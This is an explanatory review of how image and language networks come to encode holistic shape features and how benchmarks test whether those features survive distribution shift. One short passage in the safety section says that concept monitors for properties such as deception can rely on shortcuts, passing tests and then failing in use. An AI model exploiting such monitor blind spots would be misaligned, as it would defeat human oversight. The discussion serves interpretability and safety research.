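# How neural networks come to represent holistic features, and whether those features stay stable under distribution shift

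## What is a holistic feature, and what does it mean for one to stay stable?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through several layers of arithmetic. An image enters the network as numbers giving the brightness of each pixel, and a text enters as a list of numbers for each word or word fragment. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. A layer's outputs are called its activations, and each unit that produces one is called a neuron. The last layer produces the network's answer, such as one score for "wolf" and another for "husky".

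A network's weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them by gradient descent. The training program compares the network's outputs on a batch of examples with the right answers and computes an error, called the loss. It then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times. This procedure rewards right answers on the training examples but puts no condition on how the layers in between arrive at them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, traces the whole difficulty of the field to the fact that people design the learning procedure without choosing what it produces.

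Most current language models and many image models are transformers. A transformer keeps a separate list of activations for each word fragment or image patch, and its attention layers move information between these positions. This lets it combine information from distant parts of an input at a single position.

### Local, holistic and compositional features

A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes in its internal activity. A single neuron may encode it, for example by activating for the colour blue and little else. A feature can also be a direction across many neurons. If h is the list of a layer's activations and φ is a fixed list of the same length, multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products gives a single number, φ·h, which can track how strongly a property is present even when no individual neuron does. One proposed reason that features are spread across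 neurons is superposition, the idea that networks encode more features than they have neurons, so features must share them. Barez and colleagues treat superposition as a hypothesis and single directions as an approximation that works in some settings and fails in others.

A holistic feature depends on how the parts of an input are arranged or related, and not on any part alone. A local feature, by contrast, can be computed from a small region of an image or a few neighbouring words. For example, a network might recognise a wolf by the texture of its fur, which is a local feature because a patch a few dozen pixels across is enough to detect it. The network might instead use the arrangement of the ears, muzzle, back and legs, which is a holistic feature. Cutting the photograph into squares and shuffling them destroys this arrangement but preserves most of the fur texture.

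The same contrast appears in the sentence "The keys to the old cabinet are missing." A network that used the local rule of matching the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinet", would produce "is". To produce "are" reliably, a network has to work out that "to the old cabinet" modifies "keys" and that "keys" is the subject, which depends on how the words relate to each other.

A holistic feature can require more computation than a local one, as an image of two pixels shows. Suppose each pixel, x₁ and x₂, is either +1 (white) or −1 (black), with all four combinations equally common. "The left pixel is white" is a local feature, while "the two pixels match" is a holistic one, equal to the product x₁x₂. Knowing one pixel leaves the chance of a match at one half. A weighted sum of both pixels can't identify a match either. Whatever the weights, the sums for the two matches average zero, and so do the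 sums for the two mismatches, so no single threshold can put the matches on one side and the mismatches on the other. A network therefore needs a nonlinear layer that combines the pixels before it can encode whether they match.

A compositional feature is built from reusable parts that keep their meaning in new combinations. A network that encodes "red" and "square" separately has the parts needed to represent a red square, even if none appeared in training. Being compositional is different from being holistic. A template that stored the layout of one wolf photograph would be holistic because it would depend on the whole arrangement, but it would contain no separate ear or leg that the network could reuse for a fox. A detector that adds up evidence for stripes and hooves anywhere in an image is compositional but not holistic, because it consists of reusable parts and ignores their arrangement.

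A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. If most wolves in a training set stand in snow, snow is a shortcut to "wolf". The noun nearest the verb is a shortcut to the verb's form, because in short sentences it is usually the subject. Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on how it relates to the data, so the term is independent of the other distinctions. A local cue such as fur texture may be quite dependable, and a holistic property can be a shortcut, for instance if photographers happened to centre the wolves and place the huskies beside their owners.

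### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a network was trained on and the inputs it receives later. Test inputs from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution, and those from a different source are called out-of-distribution, or OOD. The main kinds of shift occur in both images and text.

| Kind of shift | In an image | In a sentence |
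| --- | --- | --- |
| Corruption | Noise or blur over an ordinary photograph | Typing errors |
| Change of style | A pencil sketch in place of a photograph | A chat message in place of a news report |
| Broken correlation | A wolf on a beach, without the usual snow | A noun next to the verb that differs in number from the subject |
| New combination | A known shape in a colour it never had in training | Known words in a construction that never contained them in training |

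These shifts remove different information. Blur removes fine fur texture but leaves the rough outline, while a sketch removes both colour and texture. A beach background leaves the animal itself unchanged, so a network that relied on fur could still recognise it without any feature for shape. This is one reason researchers also build images in which shape and texture conflict. Success under one kind of shift is therefore weak evidence of success under another, and calling a feature "robust" means little without specifying the shift.

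### Four meanings of stability

Researchers use the word "stable" for several things that are easily confused. Here, a feature is stable if it tracks a property on the training distribution and still tracks the same property after the inputs shift. Suppose φ·h is high for photographs of wolves and low for other photographs. The feature is stable under a shift to sketches if φ·h is also high for sketches of wolves, and only for those. It is unstable if φ·h is low for sketched wolves, or high for something unrelated, such as dense pencil hatching. The feature can also remain stable while the network's behaviour fails, because the later layers, whose weights were fitted to photographs, no longer use it properly.

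A feature is stable across training time if it persists from one checkpoint (a copy of the network saved part-way through training) to the next. A feature can persist without being a good one. For example, a snow detector might form early and remain until the end.

A seed sets the random starting point of a training run, so the same training procedure produces different networks from different seeds. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a paper on theories of what networks have in common, cites earlier findings that these networks differ measurably in their internal activity. When a feature does recur across seeds, that suggests the data and the architecture favour it, and that it did not arise by luck. But if the training images show wolves in snow, every seed may well produce a network that detects snow rather than wolves.

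Stability across the examples used to find a feature is a property of the measurement. A researcher who estimates φ from 200 labelled sentences may get a noticeably different direction using a different 200, even though the network has not changed.

Barez and colleagues group much of this under "stability" in their scheme for grading interpretability findings. The term includes agreement across seeds, checkpoints, method settings and paraphrases of the input. The grouping suits their purpose, since a finding that vanishes when any of these changes is suspect. Of these kinds of agreement, only the one across paraphrases bears directly on whether a concept carries over to unfamiliar inputs, and a paraphrase is a mild shift.

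### Tools for reading a network

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations to predict some property, such as the number of objects in an image. If the probe predicts well on activations it was not trained on, the activations contain information about that property in a form that is easy to extract.

Ablation means switching off or restricting part of a network and observing how the output changes. A related method, activation patching, copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. If this moves the output towards the answer for the first input, the copied activations help determine the output.

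A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It learns the dictionary under a training objective that favours accurate reconstruction with few active features, so the researcher does not have to decide in advance what to look for. The resulting dictionary is somewhat arbitrary, though. According to Barez and colleagues, SAEs that differ only in random seed often share fewer than half of their features.

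A circuit is a subnetwork that carries out one identifiable behaviour. For example, researchers have traced how small transformers continue the sequence A B C A B with C. One attention component marks each position with the item before it, and a later component uses those marks to find what followed the earlier B.

Similarity measures compare two sets of activations for the same inputs. The fifth neuron in one network need not correspond to the fifth in another, so these measures mostly compare relations among inputs. Representational similarity analysis computes the distances between all pairs of inputs in each network and measures how well the two sets of distances agree. Centred kernel alignment does much the same with pairwise similarities instead of distances. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap compares only each input's nearest neighbours in the two networks.

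*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the scores need a baseline. With n inputs and k neighbours each, two unrelated networks share a fraction k/(n−1) of neighbours by chance, or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs. For kernel alignment, the chance level grows with the number of neurons relative to the number of inputs, so wide networks look similar even when they are unrelated. Reporting the best match over all pairs of layers also inflates the score, since two 12-layer networks have 144 such pairs. The paper proposes shuffling which input goes with which many times and counting only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produce.

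### Information that is present and information that is used

A probe can succeed on information that plays no part in the network's answer. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found this in an image model, along with the reverse, where a probe fails on information the network uses. They further trained a vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles, from one to ten per image, until it made no errors. A vision transformer has a list of activations for each image patch and another, called the summary token, for the whole image.

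In the final layers, probes on the image patches that held objects recovered the total count with more than 90% accuracy, but copying those patches' activations from one image into another didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, probes on the same patches recovered the count poorly, but copying the activations had a strong effect. Copying one object's activations from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though that object was already present in both images. Probes could recover the count from the summary token by the middle layers, but copying that token's activations between images changed the answer only near the end of the network.

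Huang and Chang checked 20 image pairs, all on a single trained network and an artificial task. If the answer is read from the summary token, part of the final-layer result also follows from the model's design, because nothing at the patches can reach that token after the last attention layer. The middle-layer result has no such simple explanation, and it is a bigger problem for anyone who relies on probes, because a search by probe accuracy would have missed activations that drove the answer.

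Research on language models supports the same conclusion. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes an experiment that used an SAE to divide the features a probe relies on into those that also influence the model's output and those that matter only to the probe. Ablating the shared features flipped the model's output far more often than ablating the same number of probe-only or random features. *Before the Choice* (2026) recounts a 2021 report by Ravichander and colleagues that probes can score highly for properties a model does not need for its task. So a probe that finds "shape" in an image model shows that shape can be recovered from the model's representations. To show that the model's answers depend on shape, researchers have to intervene on that feature, and they have to repeat the intervention on shifted inputs before they can make any claim about stability.

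### Why it matters for AI safety, and the natural abstraction hypothesis

Some safety researchers hope to read concepts such as deception from a model's activations, and others try to train desirable concepts into it. Both approaches are useful only if the concept means the same thing on untested inputs. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that ordinary testing cannot establish this. Training data usually leave many solutions open (underspecification), so two networks that perform equally well in training may compute their answers differently and behave differently on other inputs. A monitor that relied on a shortcut would pass its tests and then fail in use. Probes for truthfulness have already had trouble with new kinds of text.

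The problem would be smaller if different learners tended to arrive at the same concepts. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed that they do. He defines abstraction as summarising the information about one chunk of the world that is relevant far away from it. For example, predicting how a tank of gas affects its surroundings requires its temperature and pressure, but not the positions of its molecules. Under his natural abstraction hypothesis, such summaries are small compared with the systems they describe, most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and a wide range of learners converge on approximately the same ones.

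*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves when one agent's concept must be translatable into another's. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different internal variables. Suppose also that each agent's variable accounts for everything the two parts have in common, a condition called mediation. Then the first agent's variable is guaranteed to be computable from whatever variable the second agent uses if and only if the first agent's variable is also redundant, meaning that X₁ alone determines it and so does X₂ alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions for two well-separated regions of the gas.

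Anything recoverable from each part separately is information the parts share, and the second agent's variable must capture all such information. The condition is also necessary, because the second agent could use X₁ or X₂ itself as its variable, so the guarantee fails unless each one alone is enough to recover the first agent's variable. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result.

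The theorem bears only indirectly on holistic features. It assumes that the agents agree in their predictions, so if two networks agree on photographs but disagree on sketches, its guarantee does not hold for the sketches. It also takes the division into parts as given, and which features qualify depends heavily on that division. Wentworth and Lorell give the colour of a bicycle as an example of a redundant quantity, because any small patch of the bicycle reveals it. By the same standard, fur texture nearly qualifies, but the shape of a wolf does not, since no single patch determines it. If the parts are separate views of the same animal, shape becomes a much better candidate because each view reveals it. The theorem also does not establish that gradient descent finds such variables.

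The measurements so far partly support the hypothesis. Gröger and colleagues found that the apparent convergence of image and language models on a common overall geometry largely disappeared after correcting for chance similarity. Inputs still had similar neighbours across the models' representations, but the distances between those neighbours did not match. *From Plato to Aristotle* compares four studies of convergence that apply different criteria and reach conflicting conclusions about the same models.

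*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay written as a less ambitious alternative, accepts that convergence happens but disputes what it implies. It draws an analogy to biology, where sharks and dolphins came to look alike because both had to move fast through water. Their body shape depends on having a spine, and squid, which have none, look nothing like them despite living in the same water. The essay argues that concepts in networks may likewise converge only among learners with similar data, architecture and training.

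Its main example is image classifiers, which label ordinary photographs as people do but label an apple a toaster after a barely visible change to the pixels. Fort and a co-author trained classifiers to give consistent answers across several resolutions of the same image. People could recognise the changes needed to fool these classifiers. For example, the change from "cloud" to "mountain" added a dark contour and used the white of the cloud as snow. *An Ontology of Representations*, another critical essay, adds that even a very broad dataset depends on human instruments and choices about what to record. If these objections are right, two networks can share a feature on ordinary photographs but differ on altered ones, and how far the shared feature extends will depend on the details of training.

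## How do tests tell whether an image model recognises whole shapes?

A wolf's shape and its fur texture appear together in ordinary photographs, so researchers have to alter the images to find out which one a network uses. They either make the two cues conflict or remove one. Three such tests, published between 2018 and 2025, have led to conclusions that look contradictory, largely because "shape" means something different in each.

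Most of the networks in these tests learned from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes. Many are convolutional networks, or CNNs. Each neuron in a convolutional layer takes its input from a small window of the layer below, and the same weights apply at every position in the image. The region of the image that can affect a neuron grows from layer to layer, so neurons in late layers could respond to whole objects, but training doesn't force them to. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN with 50 layers, appears in nearly every experiment below.

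BagNets are variants of ResNet-50 in which each neuron receives input from a region at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels across, depending on the version, in an image 224 pixels wide, so they cannot detect how distant parts are arranged. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports that the 33-pixel version still places the right class among its five best guesses for 86% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Local features are therefore enough for most of the task, and a high ImageNet score is not evidence that a model uses holistic features.

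### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues first removed texture from images by turning objects into black silhouettes or reducing them to edges. CNNs did far worse on these images than people did. But the networks were trained on photographs and never on silhouettes, so they might have failed because the style was unfamiliar, not because they lacked features for shape. To get around this problem, the cue-conflict test uses images that keep more of the statistics of natural pictures but contain two cues that point to different classes.

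The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle, and 48 images of textures, three for each category. Elephant skin served as the elephant texture, and a crowd of bottles as the bottle texture. The researchers combined one object photograph with one texture image by style transfer, a method that adjusts an image's pixels until a trained network's activations match two targets. The first target is the object photograph's activations at each position. The second is the set of correlations between the texture image's activations, averaged over all positions, which discards information about where anything was. This could produce, for example, a cat covered in elephant skin. The researchers made five images for each of the 16 × 16 category combinations, 1,280 in total, and excluded from the analysis the 80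 whose shape and texture came from the same category.

The researchers then mapped each network's 1,000 classes onto the 16 categories and counted the answers. If n_s answers match the shape and n_t match the texture, then

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t).

Geirhos and colleagues tested image models on pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. They measured shape bias, the percentage of answers that match the shape among those that match either the shape or the texture. ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 22.1%, and three other CNNs scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. People who saw the same images briefly and clicked on one of 16 icons scored 95.9%. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that CNNs trained on ImageNet classify mainly by texture. They attributed this to the training images and not to the architecture, because a ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81% when they trained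 it on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class.

Shape bias became the standard measure of shape use, but because it is a ratio, it can rise simply because a network names fewer textures. If a network names the shape in 20% of the images and the texture in 60%, its shape bias is 20/80, or 25%. If further training leaves shapes at 20% and cuts textures to 5%, its shape bias rises to 20/25, or 80%, although it recognises no more shapes than before. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that is right about 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that is right about 80% and 20%.

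Such low figures are common in practice. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet-trained CNNs answer with any of the 1,000 classes, the top answer matched the shape in an average of only 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. Restricting the answers to a few categories raised these figures to 20% and 30%, but it replaced many of the networks' top answers with lower-ranked ones. People had trouble with the images too. Their agreement about which texture an image contained was 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so many of the images may not contain two recognisable cues.

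The background also affects the result. In the original images, the texture fills the whole picture, not just the object. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) faded the surrounding texture to white in steps. They checked whether a network's activations for each image were closer to those for an image with the same shape or one with the same texture. Shape matches became more common in every model as the background faded. The vision transformers went from a strong texture preference to 70–80% shape matches, while the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 ended only slightly above half.

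Their measure was also flawed, because an untrained ResNet-50 favoured shape too. Its score fell to about chance when the experimenters used unfamiliar shapes at random positions, so overlapping pixels probably explain much of its earlier score. The trained ResNet-50 and the vision transformers still chose shape more often than their untrained counterparts on these unfamiliar shapes, which suggests that training had taught them something about shape.

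### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raised three objections to the cue-conflict experiment. First, the texture images contain colour and fragments of contour as well as texture, so an answer that matches them may not be based on texture. Second, the texture covers the background, so a CNN can gather evidence for it from a much larger area than for the shape. Third, people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. The icons are unlikely to explain the whole human result, because people still showed a substantial shape bias when Geirhos and colleagues repeated the experiment with an instruction to choose the texture.

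Burgert and colleagues also questioned whether the cue a network prefers when two cues conflict is the one it depends on. A network might follow the more conspicuous cue in a conflict but still recognise objects well without it in a normal photograph. They therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained.

Cutting each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the nine pieces, each about 75 pixels wide, disrupted global shape. Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, disrupted local shape as well. A bilateral filter reduced texture by averaging each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. Converting the image to grey removed colour. Twenty people and twelve networks classified versions of 800 photographs in 16 categories, and this time people chose from a list of words. The table gives accuracy on the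 altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| Vision transformer trained on images with captions (CLIP) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

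The standard ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy when 37-pixel pieces of the image were shuffled, even though shuffling leaves the texture inside each piece untouched. A network that relied on texture, as Geirhos and colleagues had described this kind of network, should have lost much less. Shuffling 75-pixel pieces reduced accuracy by only 17%, although this also destroys the outline of the animal. The information the network uses must therefore lie mostly in regions that fit inside a 75-pixel piece but not a 37-pixel one, such as the contour of an ear or a muzzle. Burgert and colleagues call this local shape.

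The 28% and 80% figures are hard to compare directly because the two alterations are not equally severe. In the researchers' measurements on a separate set of images, bilateral filtering left about half of the fine texture, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left less than a fifth of the edge structure. A stronger filter might have reduced the network's performance more. The failure on shuffled pieces is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the filter's settings.

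BagNets do well on ImageNet with windows of 33 pixels, which would fit inside the shuffled pieces. An ordinary ResNet-50 therefore either uses larger features than it needs or is disrupted by something else in the shuffled images. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* (Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck, 2023) describes two possible causes of such disruption. Shuffling pixels damages the parts as well as their arrangement, and it creates artificial high-contrast edges where the pieces meet.

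Farahat and colleagues avoided both problems by shuffling activations instead of pixels. They trained a network with small windows, froze it, then trained a second network on its activations, either in their original positions or shuffled. They concluded that CNNs do learn how parts are arranged, but only up to an intermediate scale that depends on the data. Adding a second network that could combine features from across the image helped only a little with photographs but a great deal with sketches, which have no texture for the network to use.

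Training data made a similar difference in the suppression experiments. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on satellite images, it relied on texture much more than when it was trained on everyday photographs. When trained on several sets of medical images, it depended heavily on colour. Even within ImageNet, about 12% of classes differed from the general pattern. Recognition of zebras, corn and stone walls, for example, depended unusually little on local shape.

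These results don't make the standard ResNet-50 a holistic recogniser, because an ear's contour is still a local feature. Geirhos and colleagues and Burgert and colleagues both describe networks that work largely from local evidence, but they disagree about whether that evidence is surface pattern or the contours of parts. The suppression test is also poorly suited to detecting holistic features. People can recognise whole shapes, yet they kept 97% of their accuracy when the nine large pieces were out of order, because a photograph usually contains enough other evidence to identify the object.

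### Two animals from the same sixteen pieces

A direct test for holistic features must use images whose classes differ only in how their parts are arranged. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) built such images in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. Each pair shows two different animals, such as a wolf and an elephant, made from the same 16 square pieces in different positions.

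Doshi and colleagues made the pairs with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a written description. At each step they ran the generator twice, once on the half-finished image with a description of a wolf, and once on the same image with its 16 pieces rearranged and a description of an elephant. They then moved the second run's noise estimate back into the original arrangement, added it to the first run's estimate, and used the sum to update the image. After many steps the image looked like a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. Every description specified a painting in black on a grey background, which kept colour and style much the same.

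The Configural Shape Score, or CSS, is the share of pairs in which a network names both animals correctly. If pair i consists of images aᵢ and bᵢ with correct answers yᵢ and zᵢ, and f is the network's answer, then

CSS = (1/N) × the number of pairs i for which f(aᵢ) = yᵢ and f(bᵢ) = zᵢ,

where N is the number of pairs. There are nine animals to choose from, so a network that guesses at random gets both right with probability 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81, or about 1.2%. A network that ignored the arrangement completely would do even worse. It would give the same answer to both images, and since the right answers differ, it would score exactly zero. Weakening a network's response to texture can't raise the score by itself either, which is the main advantage over shape bias.

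Scores across 86 trained networks ranged from near zero to near the human level. A standard ResNet-50 scored 16.67%. The highest scores came from vision transformers trained in one of two ways. DINOv2 models learn from unlabelled images to produce consistent activations for different views of the same image. SigLIP and EVA-CLIP models learn to match images with their captions.

ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained on labelled images, named 76.35% of ImageNet photographs correctly and had a CSS of 23.61%. A SigLIP model with the same basic architecture reached 74.96% on ImageNet and a CSS of 77.78%. Neither ImageNet accuracy nor the use of a transformer can explain the gap in CSS. The gap does look larger because CSS requires a network to name both images in a pair correctly. If a network's errors on the two images were independent, these scores would correspond to naming about 49% and 88%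 of single images correctly.

The scores come from a small set of images. Human participants saw 144 images, or 72 pairs, and the networks' scores are multiples of 1/72. ViT-B/16 got 17 pairs right and SigLIP got 56. If the pairs are independent, the standard error of a score p is √(p(1 − p)/72), which is about 5 percentage points for both models. The 54-point gap between them is more than seven times the standard error of the difference, so chance can't explain it. But a 95% range for a single model extends about 10 points in each direction, so the order of models with similar scores means little.

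The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the 72 pairs involve only nine animals. Nine animals give 9 × 8 = 72 ordered choices of two different animals, so the set may contain one pair for each choice. If Doshi and colleagues built it that way, a network that could not recognise painted lizards would fail 16 of the 72 pairs for that reason alone.

Part of SigLIP's advantage may also come from familiarity with the style of the test images rather than from holistic features. The test images are paintings on grey, and the captioned web images SigLIP was trained on include many more paintings than ImageNet does. Testing the same networks on ordinary generated paintings of the nine animals, without the shared pieces, would show how much of the advantage comes from style.

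A network might also pass the test using only local cues. Rearranging the pieces changes which edges meet at the seams, so a detector placed across a seam could in principle tell the two arrangements apart. Doshi and colleagues checked this with BagNets, which can detect edges at the seams but not the overall layout. The three versions got 2, 1 and 4 pairs right out of 72, close to the 0.9 expected from guessing. This rules out the use of seams by detectors up to 33 pixels wide. The pieces are 64 pixels wide, so the control is weaker evidence against larger detectors that span a seam without covering the whole animal. *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this gap, reporting that CSS collapses in high-scoring models when the influence of distant patches is removed in the middle layers.

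### Higher shape bias without better shape recognition

Doshi and colleagues also tested three changes to training or architecture. One was training on stylised images, as Geirhos and colleagues had done. Another was adversarial training, in which a network learns from images with small pixel changes chosen to cause as many errors as possible. The third was top-k sparsity, which keeps only the strongest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. All three raised shape bias substantially but had little or no effect on CSS. With 72 pairs, a gain of a few points in a single network would be hard to detect, so we can safely conclude only that none of the changes had a large effect.

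Across all 86 networks, the correlation between CSS and shape bias was 0.64, so each score accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other (0.64² ≈ 0.41). A high shape bias is therefore weak evidence of holistic features, even in networks that reach it by training on images in a planned order.

A separate benchmark with more categories gave similar results for stylised and adversarial training. In *Semantic Apertures*, Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou (2026) took 600 photographs in 100 categories, extracted each object's rim, dark structural regions and internal edges, and showed these in black on a plain grey background. A standard ResNet-50 named 32.2% of the shapes, compared with 21.3% for the version trained on stylised images and 12.4% for the adversarially trained version.

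Both altered networks were also less accurate on the original photographs, but this doesn't fully explain the result, because the three networks kept 35%, 28% and 15% of their accuracy on those photographs. Vadaei and colleagues note that they compared existing networks and did not isolate the effect of training. Their results also resemble the comparison between ViT-B/16 and SigLIP. A ViT-B/16 trained on labels correctly identified 31.8% of the shapes and SigLIP2, a successor of SigLIP, correctly identified 65.1%, although both were right on about 90% of the photographs. These shapes are cut-outs, not paintings, so familiarity with painted animals can't explain all of SigLIP's advantage.

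Kim and colleagues reach the same conclusion about adversarial training but a different one about stylised training. They replaced the cue-conflict images with separate shape and texture images, and scored networks by how highly they ranked the correct class among all possible answers. On this benchmark, the apparent shape preference from adversarial training disappeared, and the networks were no more sensitive to either cue. However, three ResNet-50 networks trained to favour shape did show a stronger shape preference. This preference is again a ratio, and the benchmark's shape images contain distinctive local contours as well as outlines, so the result is compatible with an unchanged CSS.

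Kim and colleagues' validation of their benchmark is also somewhat circular. They took it as evidence for the benchmark that its measure of shape preference rose after training methods they expected to raise it. But researchers disagree about whether one of those methods, stylised training, improves shape recognition.

### Does a high Configural Shape Score predict robustness?

If holistic features are more stable than local ones, networks with a high CSS should perform better on altered images, and they do. Across the 86 networks, CSS had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy on noisy images and 0.76 with reliance on the foreground object rather than the background. For shape bias, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.32. CSS was also a better predictor than shape bias on two other tests that altered the frequency content of images.

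These correlations cannot show that holistic features cause the robustness. The networks also differ in training data, size and objective, any of which could raise both scores. For example, a network trained on hundreds of millions of varied web images has probably seen many paintings and grainy pictures, and would do well on both tests even if the two abilities were unrelated. The 86 networks also include several sizes of the same few models, so they provide less independent evidence than 86 unrelated networks would. A causal claim would require holding the data, size and objective fixed, changing something that raises CSS, and checking whether robustness also rises.

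Stylised training, however, can make a network more robust to noise without making it more holistic. Geirhos and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 networks that differed mainly in whether their training images were stylised. On a standard set of corrupted images, stylised training reduced the error score for one common type of noise from 79.8 to 71.2, with similar gains on two other types, yet such training hardly changes CSS. The stylised network did worse on most kinds of blur, and its average error over 15 corruptions was 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 76.7, despite its much higher shape bias. Training on stylised and ordinary images together reduced the average to 69.3.

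### What the tests measure and what they miss

| Test | What it measures | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cue conflict | Which of two contradictory cues a network's answers match more often | How well the network recognises either cue |
| Suppression | How much accuracy a network keeps without a cue | Whether the network could use a cue that it does not need |
| Configural Shape Score | Whether a network can recognise objects that differ only in the arrangement of large pieces | Which cue the network uses when texture is also available |

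Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a substantial fraction of the cue-conflict images were hard for both people and networks to recognise. Kim and colleagues found that networks' accuracy on the shapes in these images correlates with their accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, so shape bias may be mostly a response to local contours.

Burgert and colleagues say their alterations reduce a cue without removing it, and may add artefacts. They also warn that shuffled pieces resemble some distortions used in modern training, such as blanking out squares of an image. The improvement from 28% to 62% with modern training may therefore partly reflect practice with similar images.

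Doshi and colleagues say that their images cover only the arrangements a diffusion model can produce, and that the images test whole objects rather than compositional features. A network could therefore do well on CSS by storing each animal's layout as a fixed template. CSS also restricts answers to nine animals, so a network whose top answer is "vase" can still get credit for "frog". Kim and colleagues raise the same objection to cue-conflict tests.

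A good score on any of these tests does not show that a model's feature for shape stays stable when an object's appearance changes again. Vadaei and colleagues tested this by showing the same shapes as clear openings in a fogged mirror, with part of an unrelated scene visible through them. SigLIP2's score fell from 65.1% to 23.1%, DINOv2's from 55.4% to 6.1% and ResNet-50's from 32.2% to 1.6%. Most of the loss occurred even when the shapes appeared in fog over plain grey, with no unrelated scene visible, so low contrast and the changed appearance did more damage than the scene.

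The multimodal language model Gemini 3.8 Flash did better than people on about 500 selected images with ten possible answers. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 70% for people, while seven of the image models scored between 4% and 30%.

Vadaei and colleagues also trained probes on the activations of these seven image models. Probes trained on the isolated shapes correctly classified only 1–12% of the objects in the fogged mirrors, where guessing would give 1%. Probes trained on the mirror images did better, reaching 36% for DINOv2. The activations therefore kept some information about the object's category, though not necessarily about its shape, and the directions that identified the isolated shapes mostly did not capture it.

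## What happens inside image models that recognise whole shapes?

The models with the highest Configural Shape Scores (CSS) are vision transformers, and their design makes it fairly easy to find where they combine distant parts of an image.

A vision transformer divides an image into a grid of square patches. DINOv2-B/14, for example, divides a 224 × 224-pixel image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide. The network multiplies each patch's pixel values by learned weights to produce a list of activations, then adds a second list that encodes the patch's position. It processes a summary token alongside the patches, and a classifier usually predicts the image's class from that token's final activations.

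The patches and the summary token pass through a series of blocks, 12 in this model. Each block has an attention step and a feedforward step. The feedforward step processes every patch separately, so it can't relate one patch to another. Only attention moves information between patches. It multiplies each patch's activations by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that patch i gives to patch j is

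aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d),

where d is the length of a query and m runs over all patches. The network averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by another learned matrix and adds it to patch i's activations. Each block has several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different matrices.

The two-pixel image shows how this can produce a holistic feature. If each pixel is a patch, attention can bring the right pixel's value to the left pixel's position. The nonlinear feedforward step can then compute whether the two match. Recognising an arrangement of many parts also requires information about position. Without it, shuffling the patches would not change the summary token, because every weighted average would stay the same.

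### Restricting attention

Doshi and colleagues propose that high-scoring transformers recognise shapes in three stages. Early blocks represent each patch mostly by its own contents, such as a dark curved edge. Middle blocks update that representation using distant patches, so the same edge is represented as part of a wolf's back or an elephant's trunk, depending on the arrangement. Late blocks combine the updated representations into an answer.

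To test this, they restricted attention in one block at a time, so that each patch could receive information either only from patches within one or two steps or only from patches further away. The summary token could still draw on every patch in both conditions, so the experiment tested communication among the patches themselves.

Without the restrictions, DINOv2-B/14 had a CSS of 61.11%, or 44 of 72 pairs. Allowing only nearby patches lowered its score and changed its summary token substantially, most of all in the middle blocks. Allowing only distant patches had little or no effect. The label-trained ViT-B/16 depended less on distant patches. Its score started much lower, so it had less room to fall, but its summary token also changed less.

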